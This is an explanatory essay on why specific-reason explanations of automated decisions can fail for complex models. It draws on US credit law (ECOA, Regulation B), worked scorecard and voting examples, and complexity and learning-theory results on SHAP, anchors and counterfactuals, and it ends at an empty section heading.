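# Why Giving Specific Reasons for a Decision Can Fail When the Decision System Is Too Complex

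## The argument and where it came from

Suppose that a person applies for a car loan, a computer scores the application, and the score falls below the lender's cutoff. The lender sends a letter listing four reasons for the refusal: length of residence, length of employment, limited credit experience, and number of recent inquiries on the credit bureau report. These phrases come from a sample form that US regulators publish for lenders. Many other organizations explain decisions in much the same way, as do many software tools for explaining the output of AI systems. The term "reason-giving method" covers any procedure that explains one outcome by naming specific factors behind it.

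Selbst and Barocas (2018) observed in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, a law review article on machine learning, that "giving specific reasons for outcomes can fail where the system is too complex". Even a lender who is honest, careful and willing to tell the applicant everything may find that, for some decisions, no short list of factors properly explains the outcome.

### Five ways of giving reasons

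A principal reason is a factor that a decision maker gives a person as one of the main grounds for a decision about them, such as "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested." This phrase identifies a feature, meaning one input to a model (such as income, years of work experience, or the brightness of a pixel), but does not give an amount. Lenders can choose which features count as principal in more than one way.

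An attribution gives each feature a number for its share in the output. If the average applicant scores 600 and the refused applicant scored 560, an attribution might divide the 40-point gap into −30 for income, −15 for time in the job and +5 for time at the address. SHAP, the best-known method, computes the shares from Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a joint payoff among players. Roughly, SHAP fills in the applicant's features one at a time, records how much the expected output changes at each step, and averages each feature's changes over every possible order. A related method, LIME, fits a simple weighted sum to the model's outputs for inputs close to the applicant's and reports the weights.

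A counterfactual explanation is a statement of what would have had to differ for the outcome to change, such as "if you had earned $5,000 more, we would have given you the loan." Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed these explanations for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). They looked for "the smallest change to the world" that would produce a different answer. If each applicant is pictured as a point in a space with one axis per feature, the counterfactual is the nearest point on the other side of the line between refusal and approval.

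Finding the "nearest" change, however, requires a common scale for dollars and years, and different lenders may arrive at different scales. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) imagine one lender whose data equate a year on the job with $5,000 of income, and a competitor whose data equate it with $10,000. Suppose an applicant would qualify with either $7,000 more income or one more year of employment. The extra year is the smaller change on the first lender's scale, but the extra income is smaller on the second's. The two lenders would therefore give her different advice even if they refused her under identical rules.

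An anchor is a short rule that holds for the case and almost always goes with the same outcome. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), an early paper on the method, gives an example with a single condition, education no higher than high school. A rule's precision is the share of cases satisfying it that the model treats as it treated the original case. The method searches for the shortest rule whose precision stays above a chosen level. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) gives the example of a model that sorts restaurant reviews, with an anchor of four words. Texts that contain all four get a positive verdict 97% of the time, and the rule covers about 12% of texts. Because an anchor gives no number per feature, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, treats it as a boundary case. A rule that always goes with the same outcome, rather than almost always,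 is a sufficient reason, meaning a set of feature values that fixes the outcome whatever the other features are.

Finally, free-text rationales explain a decision in ordinary sentences. A manager or a language model might write, "I ranked this candidate lower because most of her experience is in retail." The writer can mention anything, and the method includes no check that the sentence matches what produced the ranking.

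These methods can produce different explanations of the same decision without any of them being wrong. Barocas and colleagues group principal reasons and counterfactuals as "feature-highlighting explanations", since both pick out some features and withhold the rest, but they insist that the two serve different purposes. A principal reason justifies the decision by identifying what counted most against the applicant, while a counterfactual advises her on what would be easiest to fix. An applicant with a past bankruptcy and an income slightly below the mark might be given "bankruptcy" as the principal reason and "earn $2,000 more" as the counterfactual. Barocas and colleagues warn that the advice may hide the fact that the decision depended largely on something the person cannot change.

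### "Specific reasons" in American credit law

The practice of sending such letters began with two statutes. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 regulated credit files, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibited discrimination in lending. Congress amended the 1974 act two years later to require creditors to give refused applicants written notice of the "specific reasons", according to the federal appeals court opinion in *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation* (5th Cir. 1983). The Senate report on the amendment said the requirement was meant to discourage discrimination, because creditors would know they had to explain themselves, and to show applicants where they fell short and let them correct mistakes in their files. The Federal Reserve Board then wrote the detailed rules, known as Regulation B, which require a creditor to state the principal reasons for a refusal.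 A creditor may not say only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

*Fischl* shows that a notice can fail for reasons unrelated to complexity. A man wanted to borrow $12,000 towards a BMW. A credit supervisor turned him down because his credit history was short and contained no sustained monthly payments of a comparable size. The lender told him only that "credit references are insufficient". The Fifth Circuit found this misleading, or at best excessively vague, and ruled against the lender. A person had made the decision, and the lender could have stated the grounds in one sentence.

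Selbst and Barocas base their general claim on two other cases, which are more fundamental. Both come from *Meeting the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's Specificity Requirement* (Taylor, 1980), a law review article from the early years of the duty to give specific reasons.

In one hypothetical example, a lender scores applicants on eight factors, including whether they own or rent, whether they have a home phone and what their occupation is. The lender adds up the points and refuses anyone whose total is below a cutoff. One applicant falls one point short, and on each of the eight factors a better answer would have earned him at least one more point. A better answer to any single question would therefore have got him the loan, so all eight factors have an equal claim to be principal reasons. Regulation B does not allow a creditor to leave out a principal reason, so the refusal letter should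 list all eight.

The Federal Reserve Board, however, considered more than four reasons unlikely to help an applicant, and Congress later wrote the same number into the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Barocas and colleagues point out that four is a hard limit only under that act, though in practice lenders also keep to it under Regulation B. The lender must therefore choose which reasons to give. If the applicant lost many more points on some factors than on others, ranking the factors by points lost would at least be defensible. The choice is hardest when the losses are about equal, because the lender then has no ground for preferring any of the 70 ways to pick four reasons out of eight.

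Taylor's other case was a real scoring system of the time. It awarded points for time at the present address as follows:

| Time at present address | Points |
|---|---|
| Less than 6 months | 39 |
| 6 months to 1 year 5 months | 30 |
| 1½ years to 3 years 5 months | 27 |
| 7½ years | 39 again, for the first time since the opening months |

An applicant who has lived in her apartment for two years gets 27 points, is refused, and reads "length of residence" in the letter. Regulation B permits this wording. Under the official commentary, a creditor need not write "too short a period of residence". Lenders have used this freedom. In *Higgins v. J.C. Penney, Inc.* (1986), the store had given a refused applicant reasons such as "type of bank accounts", and when she wrote twice to ask for more, it replied with identical form letters that added little.

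The applicant with the apartment will probably conclude that she should stay where she is. But another year there would add no points, and she would not reach 39 again for five and a half years, whereas moving out would give her 39 points at once. Her stay was both too short and too long to score well, which a phrase of three or four words can't convey. Specifying "too short" or "too long" would not help much, because each is true but misleading.

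Selbst and Barocas think the creditor faces a dilemma, because a simple explanation of such rules leaves something out and a complete one is likely to overwhelm the applicant with detail. The dilemma seems less severe for this scorecard than they suggest, since the residence rule fits into a four-row table. They more or less grant this later in the article, when they return to the case and say that a paragraph-long description lets one appreciate the full complexity.

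### From two scorecards to a general claim

Two scorecards, one invented and one old but real, are limited evidence for a claim about complex systems in general. Selbst and Barocas also concede that modern credit models appear not to be complex in this way, probably because the two statutes push lenders toward simpler ones. They base the general claim on their account of machine learning, in which a program derives its own rules from a large set of examples. Such a model may use a very large number of features, each of which contributes a little to a given decision. They call this the machine learning version of Taylor's eight-factor case. A full list of the influential features would be as hard to follow as the model, and a short list would be arbitrary.

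They add that someone who can get good results from a simple model has little need for a tool that extracts reasons from a complicated one. The tools are therefore most attractive when accuracy depends on a vast range of features, which is when a short list of reasons works worst. This is plausible, but it is a conjecture about practice, and it holds only if real models base their decisions on many features rather than a handful.

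The law has not made an exception for such models. The CFPB, the federal bureau that supervises consumer lending, stated in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that creditors owe applicants specific reasons even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. Selbst and Barocas raise the separate question of whether a creditor with such an algorithm can carry out this duty.

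Much depends on what "too complex" means, and Selbst and Barocas separate four complaints that people tend to confuse. A system may be secret, or it may take special training to read, and both problems are much older than machine learning. A system is inscrutable when its rules are so numerous, complex and interdependent that a person cannot follow them even with full access and the right training. Their test is whether someone can work out in their head what output the model will produce for a given input. A system is nonintuitive when a person can follow the rule but cannot see why it should hold. They take an example from the legal scholar Pauline Kim, in which employees who had installed a web browser that did not come with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. That rule is easy to follow, but it lacks any sensible account of why browsers should matter.

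The two problems need different remedies. The remedy for inscrutability is a better description of the rules, but no description of the browser rule would show that an employer is justified in using it. Most of the article is about this second problem, and its main proposal is that developers should document how they built a model. The sentence about specific reasons is in the part on inscrutability and is a preliminary step in the argument.

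Selbst and Barocas also name four mathematical properties that affect whether a person can follow a model. In a linear model, each extra unit of an input changes the output by the same amount, as when every year at an address earns two points. A model is monotonic in a feature if more of that feature always pushes the output the same way. It is continuous if small changes in the input never make the output jump. Dimensionality is the number of variables, and people can graph two or three but not thirty. Taylor's real scorecard is neither linear nor monotonic. It is also not continuous, because a tenant loses nine points on the day she completes six months.

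Of these properties, monotonicity probably matters most to the person who receives the letter, because it lets them use a named factor as advice. Barocas and colleagues imagine a model that gives higher scores to applicants with two to four years in their current job and lower scores to those with five or more. Someone who is told "length of employment" and stays in their job to improve their score may stay too long. A curve that levels off but never turns down is also nonlinear, but it doesn't cause this problem, because staying longer never lowers the score.

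The list has no separate entry for interaction, in which the effect of one feature changes with the value of another. Selbst and Barocas mention interactions only under dimensionality, as something that becomes harder to keep in mind as variables accumulate. Barocas and colleagues give an example in which more debt counts against an applicant until her income reaches a certain level, after which more debt counts in her favor. "Debt" is then not a reason unless one also knows the income. Neither of Taylor's cases contains an interaction. The hypothetical scorecard only adds points, and the points she reports for residence depend only on residence. The cases therefore illustrate too many equal factors and a factor that changes direction, but not the interdependence in the definition of inscrutability.

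An outcome-based explanation reports the facts that proved relevant to one decision, while a logic-based explanation describes some or all of the rules by which the system decides. American credit notices are outcome-based, while European data protection law asks for information about the logic. Selbst and Barocas acknowledge that a logic-based explanation would solve the problem for both of Taylor's applicants. The man who missed by a point would learn that there were eight factors, that each carried points and that he was one point short, which is more useful than a list of any four factors. Her cases thus count against short lists of factors, but not against explanation in general. Logic-based explanations fail too only when the rules are inscrutable, and the rules in both scorecards are far from that.

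A correct list of the factors that decided an applicant's case can also mislead her about how the system treats everyone else. People who learn why a system decided one case tend to assume that the same reasons apply to similar cases, which may be false when the model is complex.

### The argument in steps

Selbst and Barocas do not set out their argument formally, but it seems to need four premises. The conclusion is only that giving specific reasons can fail when a decision system is too complex, so one genuine case is enough to make it true. How often such cases occur is a separate question.

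1. A reason-giving method can report only a few factors, because people cannot make use of a long list. Experiments that give people explanations of different lengths can test this.

2. Some systems reach some decisions through many factors of similar weight, or through factors whose effect reverses, jumps or depends on other factors. Small worked cases can show that this is possible. Measurements on trained models can show how common it is, and theorems about simplicity and accuracy bear on whether designers could avoid it.

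3. For such a decision, every short list of factors leaves out or misstates much of what produced the outcome. This is partly a mathematical claim, open to proof or disproof by theorems about single decisions. Measurements can also check whether the explanations that existing methods produce are faithful, meaning that they match what the model actually computes.

4. An explanation with gaps or errors of that size does not do what people want reasons for, which is to understand a decision, to get a different one next time, or to contest it. Philosophers who hold that an incomplete reason can still explain would deny this premise. Experiments with people can test it too, by checking what they are able to do once they have the reasons.

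5. Therefore, giving specific reasons can fail where the system is too complex. Records from hiring, welfare, advertising and other fields bear on this conclusion directly, provided that one can rule out secrecy, carelessness and dishonesty as the cause of the failure.

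## How many factors a single decision can need

Some decisions depend on one factor and others on every factor in the system. Cases small enough to work by hand show that the number depends less on the size of the system than on the form of its decision rule.

### Choosing reasons from a scorecard

On an additive scorecard each factor contributes its own points, so the lender only has to decide which factors to name. The official commentary on Regulation B, first published in 1985, suggests two methods, both quoted by Barocas and colleagues. In each, the lender names the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below an average. One method uses the average for applicants whose totals were at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other uses the average for all applicants.

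The two can disagree. Take an invented card for screening job applicants, with a pass mark of 59 and an applicant who scores 37:

| Factor | Her score | Average, those who just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | 10 | 20 | 10 | 13 | 3 |
| Skills test | 12 | 18 | 6 | 17 | 5 |
| Interview | 15 | 22 | 7 | 21 | 6 |

Experience is her main weakness when she is compared with people who just pass, but her smallest when she is compared with the average applicant. People who just pass have seven more points for experience than the average applicant and only one more on each of the other factors, so switching to them as the comparison group moves experience up the list for every applicant. Ranking the factors by points lost from the maximum produces a third order. If the card awards at most 25, 30 and 30 points, she lost 15, 18 and 15,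 which puts the skills test first.

Barocas and colleagues point out that neither method in the commentary measures distance from the line between acceptance and refusal, and they doubt whether firms use either one. If we start from that line instead, the question becomes which of her scores were enough to guarantee the refusal. No single score was enough. With 10 points for experience, for example, she could still have reached 70. But any two of her scores keep the total at 55 or below, whatever the third is, so there are three sufficient reasons for the refusal, each made up of two factors.

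Computer scientists call the size of the smallest sufficient reason certificate complexity. *The Query Complexity of Certification* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2022) defines it for a model f with yes/no features. The certificate complexity of a case x is the size of the smallest set of features S such that f(y) = f(x) for every y that agrees with x on S. The certificate complexity of the whole model is the largest value for any case. The same idea applies to the screening card, where her case has the value 2, so two factors completely explain her refusal in this sense. The disagreement over rankings comes from the choice of comparison group and could arise on a card with only two factors.

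### Many small contributions

A model with 101 yes/no features that returns the majority answer works like a committee of 101 members voting on a motion. If the motion has 60 yes votes and 41 no votes, guaranteeing that it passes requires holding 51 yes votes fixed, because with only 50 fixed, the other 51 members could all vote no. The smallest sufficient reason therefore has 51 factors. Any 51 of the 60 yes votes will do, so there are about 14.8 billion such reasons, and the majority rule gives no basis for preferring one of them.

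A counterfactual is shorter, but it still involves ten members, who would all have to switch before the motion failed, and there are about 75 billion ways to choose them. The number of switches needed depends on the margin. Had the motion passed by 51 to 50, one switch would have reversed it, much as one better answer would have helped Taylor's applicant who fell a point short. The smallest sufficient reason, however, would still have contained 51 votes.

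Attributions run into the same difficulty. For a model with n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum is over every set S of features that excludes i. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random ordering of all the features. The value v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S take the values they have in the case, so the second bracket is the change in output from adding i to S.

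The formula does not specify what values the remaining features should take. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) compares several conventions. One takes the missing values from a fixed baseline case, another draws them from a background population, and another averages over members of the population who match the case on S. These conventions can give very different results. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) says that a baseline of all zeros is common, but that a suitable baseline is difficult to choose.

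For the committee, the equivalent baseline is everybody voting no. If the 60 yes votes are then switched on one at a time in random order, the output changes from 0 to 1 at the 51st. Each of the 60 is equally likely to be the 51st, so each gets 1/60 of the credit. The no votes match the baseline and get no credit. A letter naming the top four votes would cover 4/60 of the outcome, or just under 7%, and the lender would have to choose those four from 60 tied votes.

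Anchors can need fewer factors because they allow exceptions. Suppose every member not on the list votes by tossing a fair coin. Naming four yes votes then raises the chance that the motion passes from 50% to about 66%, and naming 16 raises it above 95%. If members vote in blocs, even fewer names may be enough, since knowing one vote then reveals many others. An exact sufficient reason stays the same length because it must hold for every combination of votes, including those that never occur. Features in real data are often correlated, so a count like 51 probably overstates how much a person would need to hear.

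Like Taylor's eight-factor case, the vote has a short logic-based explanation: 60 members were in favor and the motion needed 51. A committee of any size could give this kind of explanation without naming any members.

### Factors that matter only together

The parity of 20 bits is 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. A light that any of 20 switches can turn on or off works the same way. Flipping any one bit changes the parity, so every sufficient reason must include all 20 bits. Parity therefore has a certificate complexity of 20, the highest possible for a rule on 20 features.

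Under the same rule, flipping any one bit reverses the decision, so a counterfactual needs to name only one bit. A person could be told accurately, in a few words, how to reverse the decision and still have no explanation of why it went against them.

The Shapley values depend heavily on the convention for missing bits. With a uniform background, where each missing bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the expected output stays at 1/2 until the last bit is added, then jumps to 0 or 1. Each bit comes last in one of every 20 orderings, so its value is 1/20 of a jump of 1/2, or 1/40 in size. The value is positive if the output is 1 and negative if it is 0. With an all-zero baseline and an input containing seven 1s, each 1 has a value of 1/7 and each of the thirteen 0s has a value of zero, even though flipping any one of those 0s would have reversed the outcome. If the input contains six 1s, all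 20 values are zero.

Allowing exceptions doesn't help with parity. If somebody names 19 of the 20 bits and the last is a coin toss, the chance of the observed outcome is still 50%, the same as if they had named none. In the committee example, naming four votes at least shifted the odds.

Lenders are unlikely to score applicants by parity, but the example isolates the effect of interaction between features. A milder case is the model in which debt counts against an applicant only until her income reaches a certain level. There the lender's letter has to cite debt and income together, which is manageable. Explaining a decision gets harder as more features interact at once.

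### When one factor settles the case

Suppose a lender refuses everyone under 18 and uses a neural network with a billion parameters to assess everyone else. For a 16-year-old applicant, age alone is a sufficient reason for refusal, so her case has a certificate complexity of 1 regardless of the network's size.

A large decision tree avoids the possible objection that the network plays no part in her case. The tree reaches its answer through a series of yes/no questions. A balanced tree with about a million endpoints asks 20 questions to reach any one of them, and the 20 answers together determine the outcome. The tree contains about a million rules, too many for anyone to hold in mind, but no decision needs more than 20 factors, and many may need fewer.

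The number of factors needed can also vary between decisions by the same model. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) uses a toy model that chooses an outing based on the temperature and a friend's favorite activity. On hot days it picks the beach. It picks the mountain on a mild day if the friend likes climbing or on a freezing day if she likes skiing, and otherwise it picks the cinema. The heat alone is enough to explain a trip to the beach. If the day is freezing and the friend likes reading, the model picks the cinema, and explaining that choice requires both facts.

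The cinema case also has no essential facts, meaning facts that would have led to a different outing however they were changed. A hot day would have meant the beach, but a mild one would still have meant the cinema. A friend who liked skiing would have meant the mountain, but one who liked climbing would not. Changing both facts might also have left the decision the same. Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method of explanation can always return an answer while naming only facts that belong to the case and guaranteeing that replacing those facts with any others would change the decision.

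Principal reasons name facts from the applicant's file, and she may suppose that the decision would have been different without them. She can be wrong even when the system uses only two features with three values each. If all features are yes/no, this problem does not arise, because each feature has only one other value.

### The cost of finding a short reason

Even when a short reason exists, finding it may take too much computation. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, worked out how hard three tasks are for three kinds of model with yes/no features. "Fast" means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

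| Task | Linear model | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check that a given set of factors is a sufficient reason | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| Find the smallest sufficient reason | Fast | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Find the fewest changes that reverse the outcome | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |

On the standard assumption that P ≠ NP, no method quickly solves every instance of a task marked NP-complete or coNP-complete. Computer scientists believe Σ₂ᵖ-complete tasks are harder still.

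In a linear model, such as a scorecard with yes/no questions, one can always find the smallest sufficient reason for a decision quickly. One ranks the features by how strongly each pushes toward the outcome, then takes them from the top until the rest cannot reverse it. A decision tree allows no such ranking, and there may be too many candidate sets of features to try. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) explains that neural networks add a second obstacle, because even checking whether one candidate set is sufficient is hard.

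A model that looks simple may still be difficult to explain. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) considers how hard it is to find which features would have to change to alter an outcome. This can be done quickly for decision trees but is intractable for decision lists, which are just if-then rules tried in order.

Finding a shorter list is easier than finding the shortest one. For the committee, the procedure starts with the 60 yes votes and drops them one at a time, checking that the remaining votes still guarantee the result. This removes nine votes and leaves 51, all of which are needed. Blanc and colleagues note that for any monotonic model this procedure needs at most one query per feature, even if nobody can see inside the model. Without monotonicity, the number of queries can double with each extra factor in the reason.

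Trimming a reason down to the factors it needs can be harder when the reason allows exceptions. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) reports that for a decision tree, one can quickly trim an exact sufficient reason until no more factors can be removed, but the same task is NP-hard for reasons that only make the outcome probable. Exact reasons are easier to trim because a factor that can't be removed at one step can't be removed later, whereas once exceptions are allowed, removing one factor may make another removable.

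Exact Shapley values follow a similar pattern. In *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) show that, with a fixed baseline, these values are fast to compute for linear regression, single decision trees, and collections of trees that add up numerical scores, but hard to compute for neural networks and collections of trees that vote on a category. Tools for these harder models often estimate the values instead, and some popular estimates have no formal guarantee of accuracy.

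For systems that keep running, such as controllers, *Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems* (2026) treats a reason as a set of events in the system's history. A smallest such set can be infinite, but there is always one that eventually repeats itself and so has a finite description. Checking a proposed reason is PSPACE-complete, which is at least as hard as any problem in the table.

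These are all worst-case results, as Barceló and colleagues acknowledge of theirs, and a particular model may be much easier to explain. For example, twenty yes/no features have about a million subsets, which an ordinary computer can search. Amgoud and Cooper prove that finding even one counterfactual is NP-hard when the model can be any logical formula. But a lender normally has approved applicants on file, and the differences between one of them and the refused applicant form a counterfactual, though perhaps a long one.

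The difficulty of computing a sufficient reason is also separate from its length. The committee and the 20 switches have long sufficient reasons that take only a few lines to work out. In a neural network, a decision may have a four-factor reason that no one can find in reasonable time.

### What a short list takes for granted

A short and accurate list can still mislead the person who receives it. Barocas and colleagues identify four assumptions behind principal reasons and counterfactuals:

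- A change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do.
- The training data supply a common scale for comparing features.
- The features matter only to the decision at hand.
- The model is stable over time, monotonic, and limited to yes-or-no outcomes.

The assumption about actions can fail even under a simple rule. Suppose a lender gives one point per $1,000 of income and five points per year in the current job, and requires 60 points. An applicant who earns $40,000 and has been in her job for three years has 55 points, so the lender tells her that $5,000 more in income would have been enough. She finds a new job that pays $48,000, but her years in the job go back to zero. Her score falls to 48, and the lender refuses her again. If she had stayed another year and received a $1,000 raise, she would have had 61 points.

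The usefulness of the advice also depends on other parts of a person's life. Barocas and colleagues mention someone who wants a new job for its health insurance and is unlikely to stay in their current job for the sake of a credit score. Lenders also retrain their models, so the advice may be out of date by the time an applicant has followed it. Wachter and colleagues want the law to treat a counterfactual as a promise that the lender must keep. An applicant may also learn how to qualify for a loan with a high interest rate but not how to get one with a low rate.

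Most of these problems have little to do with complexity. For example, the rule applied to the applicant who changed jobs had two factors, both linear and monotonic. Of the listed assumptions, monotonicity depends most directly on the shape of the model's rule, so failures of the others are weak evidence for Selbst and Barocas's claim about complex systems.

### Dispersal, interaction and instability

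Complexity itself can make a short list of reasons inadequate in at least three ways. The first is dispersal, where many factors each contribute a little, as in the committee example. Every listed factor did contribute to the decision, and showing the total score next to the pass mark can make up for the factors left out. The second is interaction, which is harder to fix because the factors have no separate contributions to add up. The person needs the rule that connects them, which is easy to state for parity but may be impossible to state briefly for a trained model.

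Third, a small change in an applicant's circumstances can change the reasons for a decision, even when every explanation is short and correct. Suppose a lender refuses people who earn less than $50,000 if they owe more than $10,000, and refuses everyone else if they have spent less than two years in their job. Two applicants each owe $12,000 and have each worked for one year. One earns $49,999 and the other $50,001. The lender correctly advises the first to pay off $2,000 and the second to stay in the job for another year. If the first pays off the $2,000 but then gets a $2 raise, the lender will refuse her again because she has less than two years in her job, a reason her letter did not mention. A model with thousands of such boundaries could produce unrelated reasons for nearly identical people.

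Even a simple model can produce unstable reasons. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients, and it used only three of the ten available features. They computed Shapley values by adding features in different orders and, at each step, averaging the predictions for patients who matched the case on the features added so far. When they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, all ten features received identical values, including the seven that the model ignored. The noise had made every measurement unique, so no patient matched any other. The first feature added was therefore credited with the whole difference between the patient's prediction and the average, and each feature came first equally often. With a fixed baseline instead, the seven unused features got zero.

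## Theorems about what an explanation of one decision can reveal

A refused applicant may hope to learn from an explanation what the lender's model would decide if she reapplied with a higher income. How much she can learn depends on which models she considers possible before she reads the explanation. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into theorems in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They conjecture that if every decision of a model has a useful explanation, the model must already be simple, which is close to the claim of Selbst and Barocas. They study post-hoc explanations, which a separate procedure computes from a finished model. They assume that this procedure is honest and calculates correctly, so dishonesty and carelessness cannot account for the failures they find.

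### What counts as informative

The definition compares two sets of models. Let F be the set of models that the recipient considers possible, f the model actually in use, x₀ her own case, and E(f, x₀) the explanation she receives. Then

F_predict = { g in F : g(x₀) = f(x₀) }

F_explain = { g in F : g(x₀) = f(x₀) and E(g, x₀) = E(f, x₀) }

F_predict is the set of models still possible once she knows her score, and F_explain is the set still possible once she has also read the explanation. If a case can have several valid explanations, F_explain contains every model for which the one she received is valid.

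An explanation is non-trivial if it rules out at least one model, which is a weak test. A decision tree, for example, gives the same output to every case that reaches the same endpoint, so its gradient (the rate at which the output changes as each feature changes) is zero except at the borders between the regions that lead to different endpoints. Telling an applicant that the gradient is zero rules out only the trees with a border running exactly through her case, so she learns almost nothing about the tree.

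Günther and colleagues therefore call an explanation informative only if F_explain is less complex than F_predict, as measured by Rademacher complexity. This quantity, which comes from learning theory, is the ability of a set of models to fit random labels:

Rₙ(F) = average over x and σ of [ max over f in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

To compute it, one draws n random cases, labels each +1 or −1 by tossing a coin, and finds the model in F whose outputs agree best with the labels. One records the average of label times output for that model, then repeats this over many draws and averages the results. A set with only one model has a complexity of 0, because coin tosses agree with it as often as they disagree. If outputs lie between −1 and 1, a set that can match any labels has a complexity of 1 and places no constraint on how the lender treats other people.

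An explanation can be faithful and still be trivial under this definition. Suppose a lender writes, "We refused you because your score was 560." The statement is faithful because it matches exactly what the model computed. But the lender would send the same letter for every model that gives the applicant 560, so F_explain equals F_predict and the explanation is trivial. An explanation is also trivial if the lender invents a plausible reason without looking at the model, or always names whichever of the applicant's features has the largest value.

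### A straight line and a wiggly one

An explanation that passes the test can fail it after a slight change in the set of possible models, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a model uses a single feature x, such as income rescaled to run evenly from −1 to 1. The recipient knows that the model is a straight line, f(x) = wx + b, with w and b both between −1 and 1. Her case is x₀ = 0 and the model's output for it is 0, so b must be 0, but the slope w could be anything from −1 to 1.

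We now draw one random case and toss a coin for its label. The best-fitting line has a slope of 1 or −1 and scores |x|, which averages ½, so F_predict has a complexity of ½. The gradient is w itself, so once the lender reports it, the applicant knows exactly which line the lender uses. Only that line remains, and the complexity falls to 0.

Next, suppose the recipient knows only that the model is a smooth curve that stays within 0.01 of such a line. The curve may contain ripples less than 0.01 high, which can have a slope of 50 if they are narrow enough. The best-fitting curve now scores |x| + 0.02, so F_predict has a complexity of 0.52. The complexity is still 0.52 after the lender reports the gradient at x₀.

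The proof takes whichever curve fits the random labels best and bends it only near x₀, the point explained, so that it has the reported slope there but the same output at x₀. The bent stretch can be short enough to contain none of the randomly drawn cases, so the altered curve fits the labels as well as before. It also agrees with the prediction and the explanation. Günther and colleagues prove this for any number of features and any sample size, and use the same idea for the set of all differentiable functions with outputs between −1 and 1.

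The wiggly model is simple enough to understand, since for practical purposes it is a line. Someone who could get the model's outputs at x = −1 and x = 1 could halve the difference between them to find the line's slope to within 0.01. The gradient fails because it describes a stretch of the curve that contains nobody else's case.

### SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals

The gradient's limits are easy to prove because it depends only on the model's behavior immediately around one case. Günther and colleagues obtain similar results for methods that also use the model's behavior farther from that case. In the table, outputs are bounded, and a Lipschitz bound limits how much the output can change per unit of distance between two cases.

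| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if the recipient knows the model is |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, or any polynomial | A function whose gradient is bounded and changes at a bounded rate, or a polynomial of bounded degree with bounded coefficients |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth, or a sum of such trees with one per feature | A tree of limited depth |
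| Anchor with exceptions | A tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | – | A tree, even of unlimited depth |
| Counterfactual: some case with the other outcome | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | A tree of limited depth, or a function with a Lipschitz bound |
| Counterfactual: the nearest case with the other outcome | – | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

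SHAP values depend on the model's average output and on its outputs for cases that share at least one feature value with the applicant, which can be far from hers. If the features are continuous, a random sample of other people will almost surely contain nobody who shares a value with her exactly. A deep enough tree can therefore put each sampled person in a separate compartment, small enough to avoid every case that SHAP uses, and give each person any label without changing the applicant's SHAP values. This holds even for a sum of trees with one per feature, where SHAP correctly recovers each feature's contribution to her score.

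Limiting the tree's depth makes the explanation informative again because it limits the number of endpoints. A tree with at most three questions on any path has at most eight endpoints. The applicant's own case takes up one, which leaves seven for matching random labels. A counterfactual fixes the outcome of a second case and takes up another endpoint, which leaves six. Trees of this depth can no longer match some labelings that they could match before, so the complexity falls.

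SHAP can also fail on a simple model when features are correlated. The version in common use fills in missing features without regard to the ones already fixed, so it evaluates the model on combinations of features that no real person has. Suppose a lender records whether applicants own a home and whether they pay property tax. The two answers always agree, and half of all applicants answer yes to both. One model approves anyone who owns a home, and a second approves anyone who pays the tax, so they treat every real applicant identically. But for an approved applicant, SHAP assigns ½ to home ownership and 0 to property tax under the first model, and the reverse under the second. Each attribution is faithful, since the models do read different features, but the difference doesn't affect how the lender treats anyone. Günther and colleagues give a similar example on a grid, in which SHAP values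 are uninformative about every case that can occur.

Whether an anchor or counterfactual succeeds depends on what it guarantees. The four-word anchor described earlier has a positive verdict 97% of the time. A deep tree can isolate any finite sample of texts containing those words, give them arbitrary verdicts, and still keep the overall rate at 97%. If an anchor has no exceptions, every model in F_explain must give the same verdict throughout the region the rule covers. The nearest counterfactual also constrains the model, because everyone closer to the applicant must get her outcome, whereas an arbitrary approved case implies nothing about the people in between.

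The fourth and last rows of the table therefore conflict with the claim that informative explanations exist only for simple functions. However, Barceló and colleagues showed that for neural networks, checking an exact sufficient reason and finding the fewest changes that reverse an outcome are both intractable in the worst case. Practical tools for counterfactuals search near the original case until they find one with the other outcome, but do not guarantee that it is the nearest.

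An exact reason may also apply to very few cases. In the committee of 101 members, a sufficient reason fixes 51 yes votes. Only one in about 2.25 quadrillion possible combinations of votes contains all 51, so the reason constrains the model in only that tiny share of cases. Günther and colleagues concede that their definition covers whether an explanation carries information, but not how much. They treat the amount as an open problem. The University of Tübingen's research project on such questions, *Theoretical guarantees for explainable machine learning*, runs until September 2028.

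### Guarantees over a neighborhood

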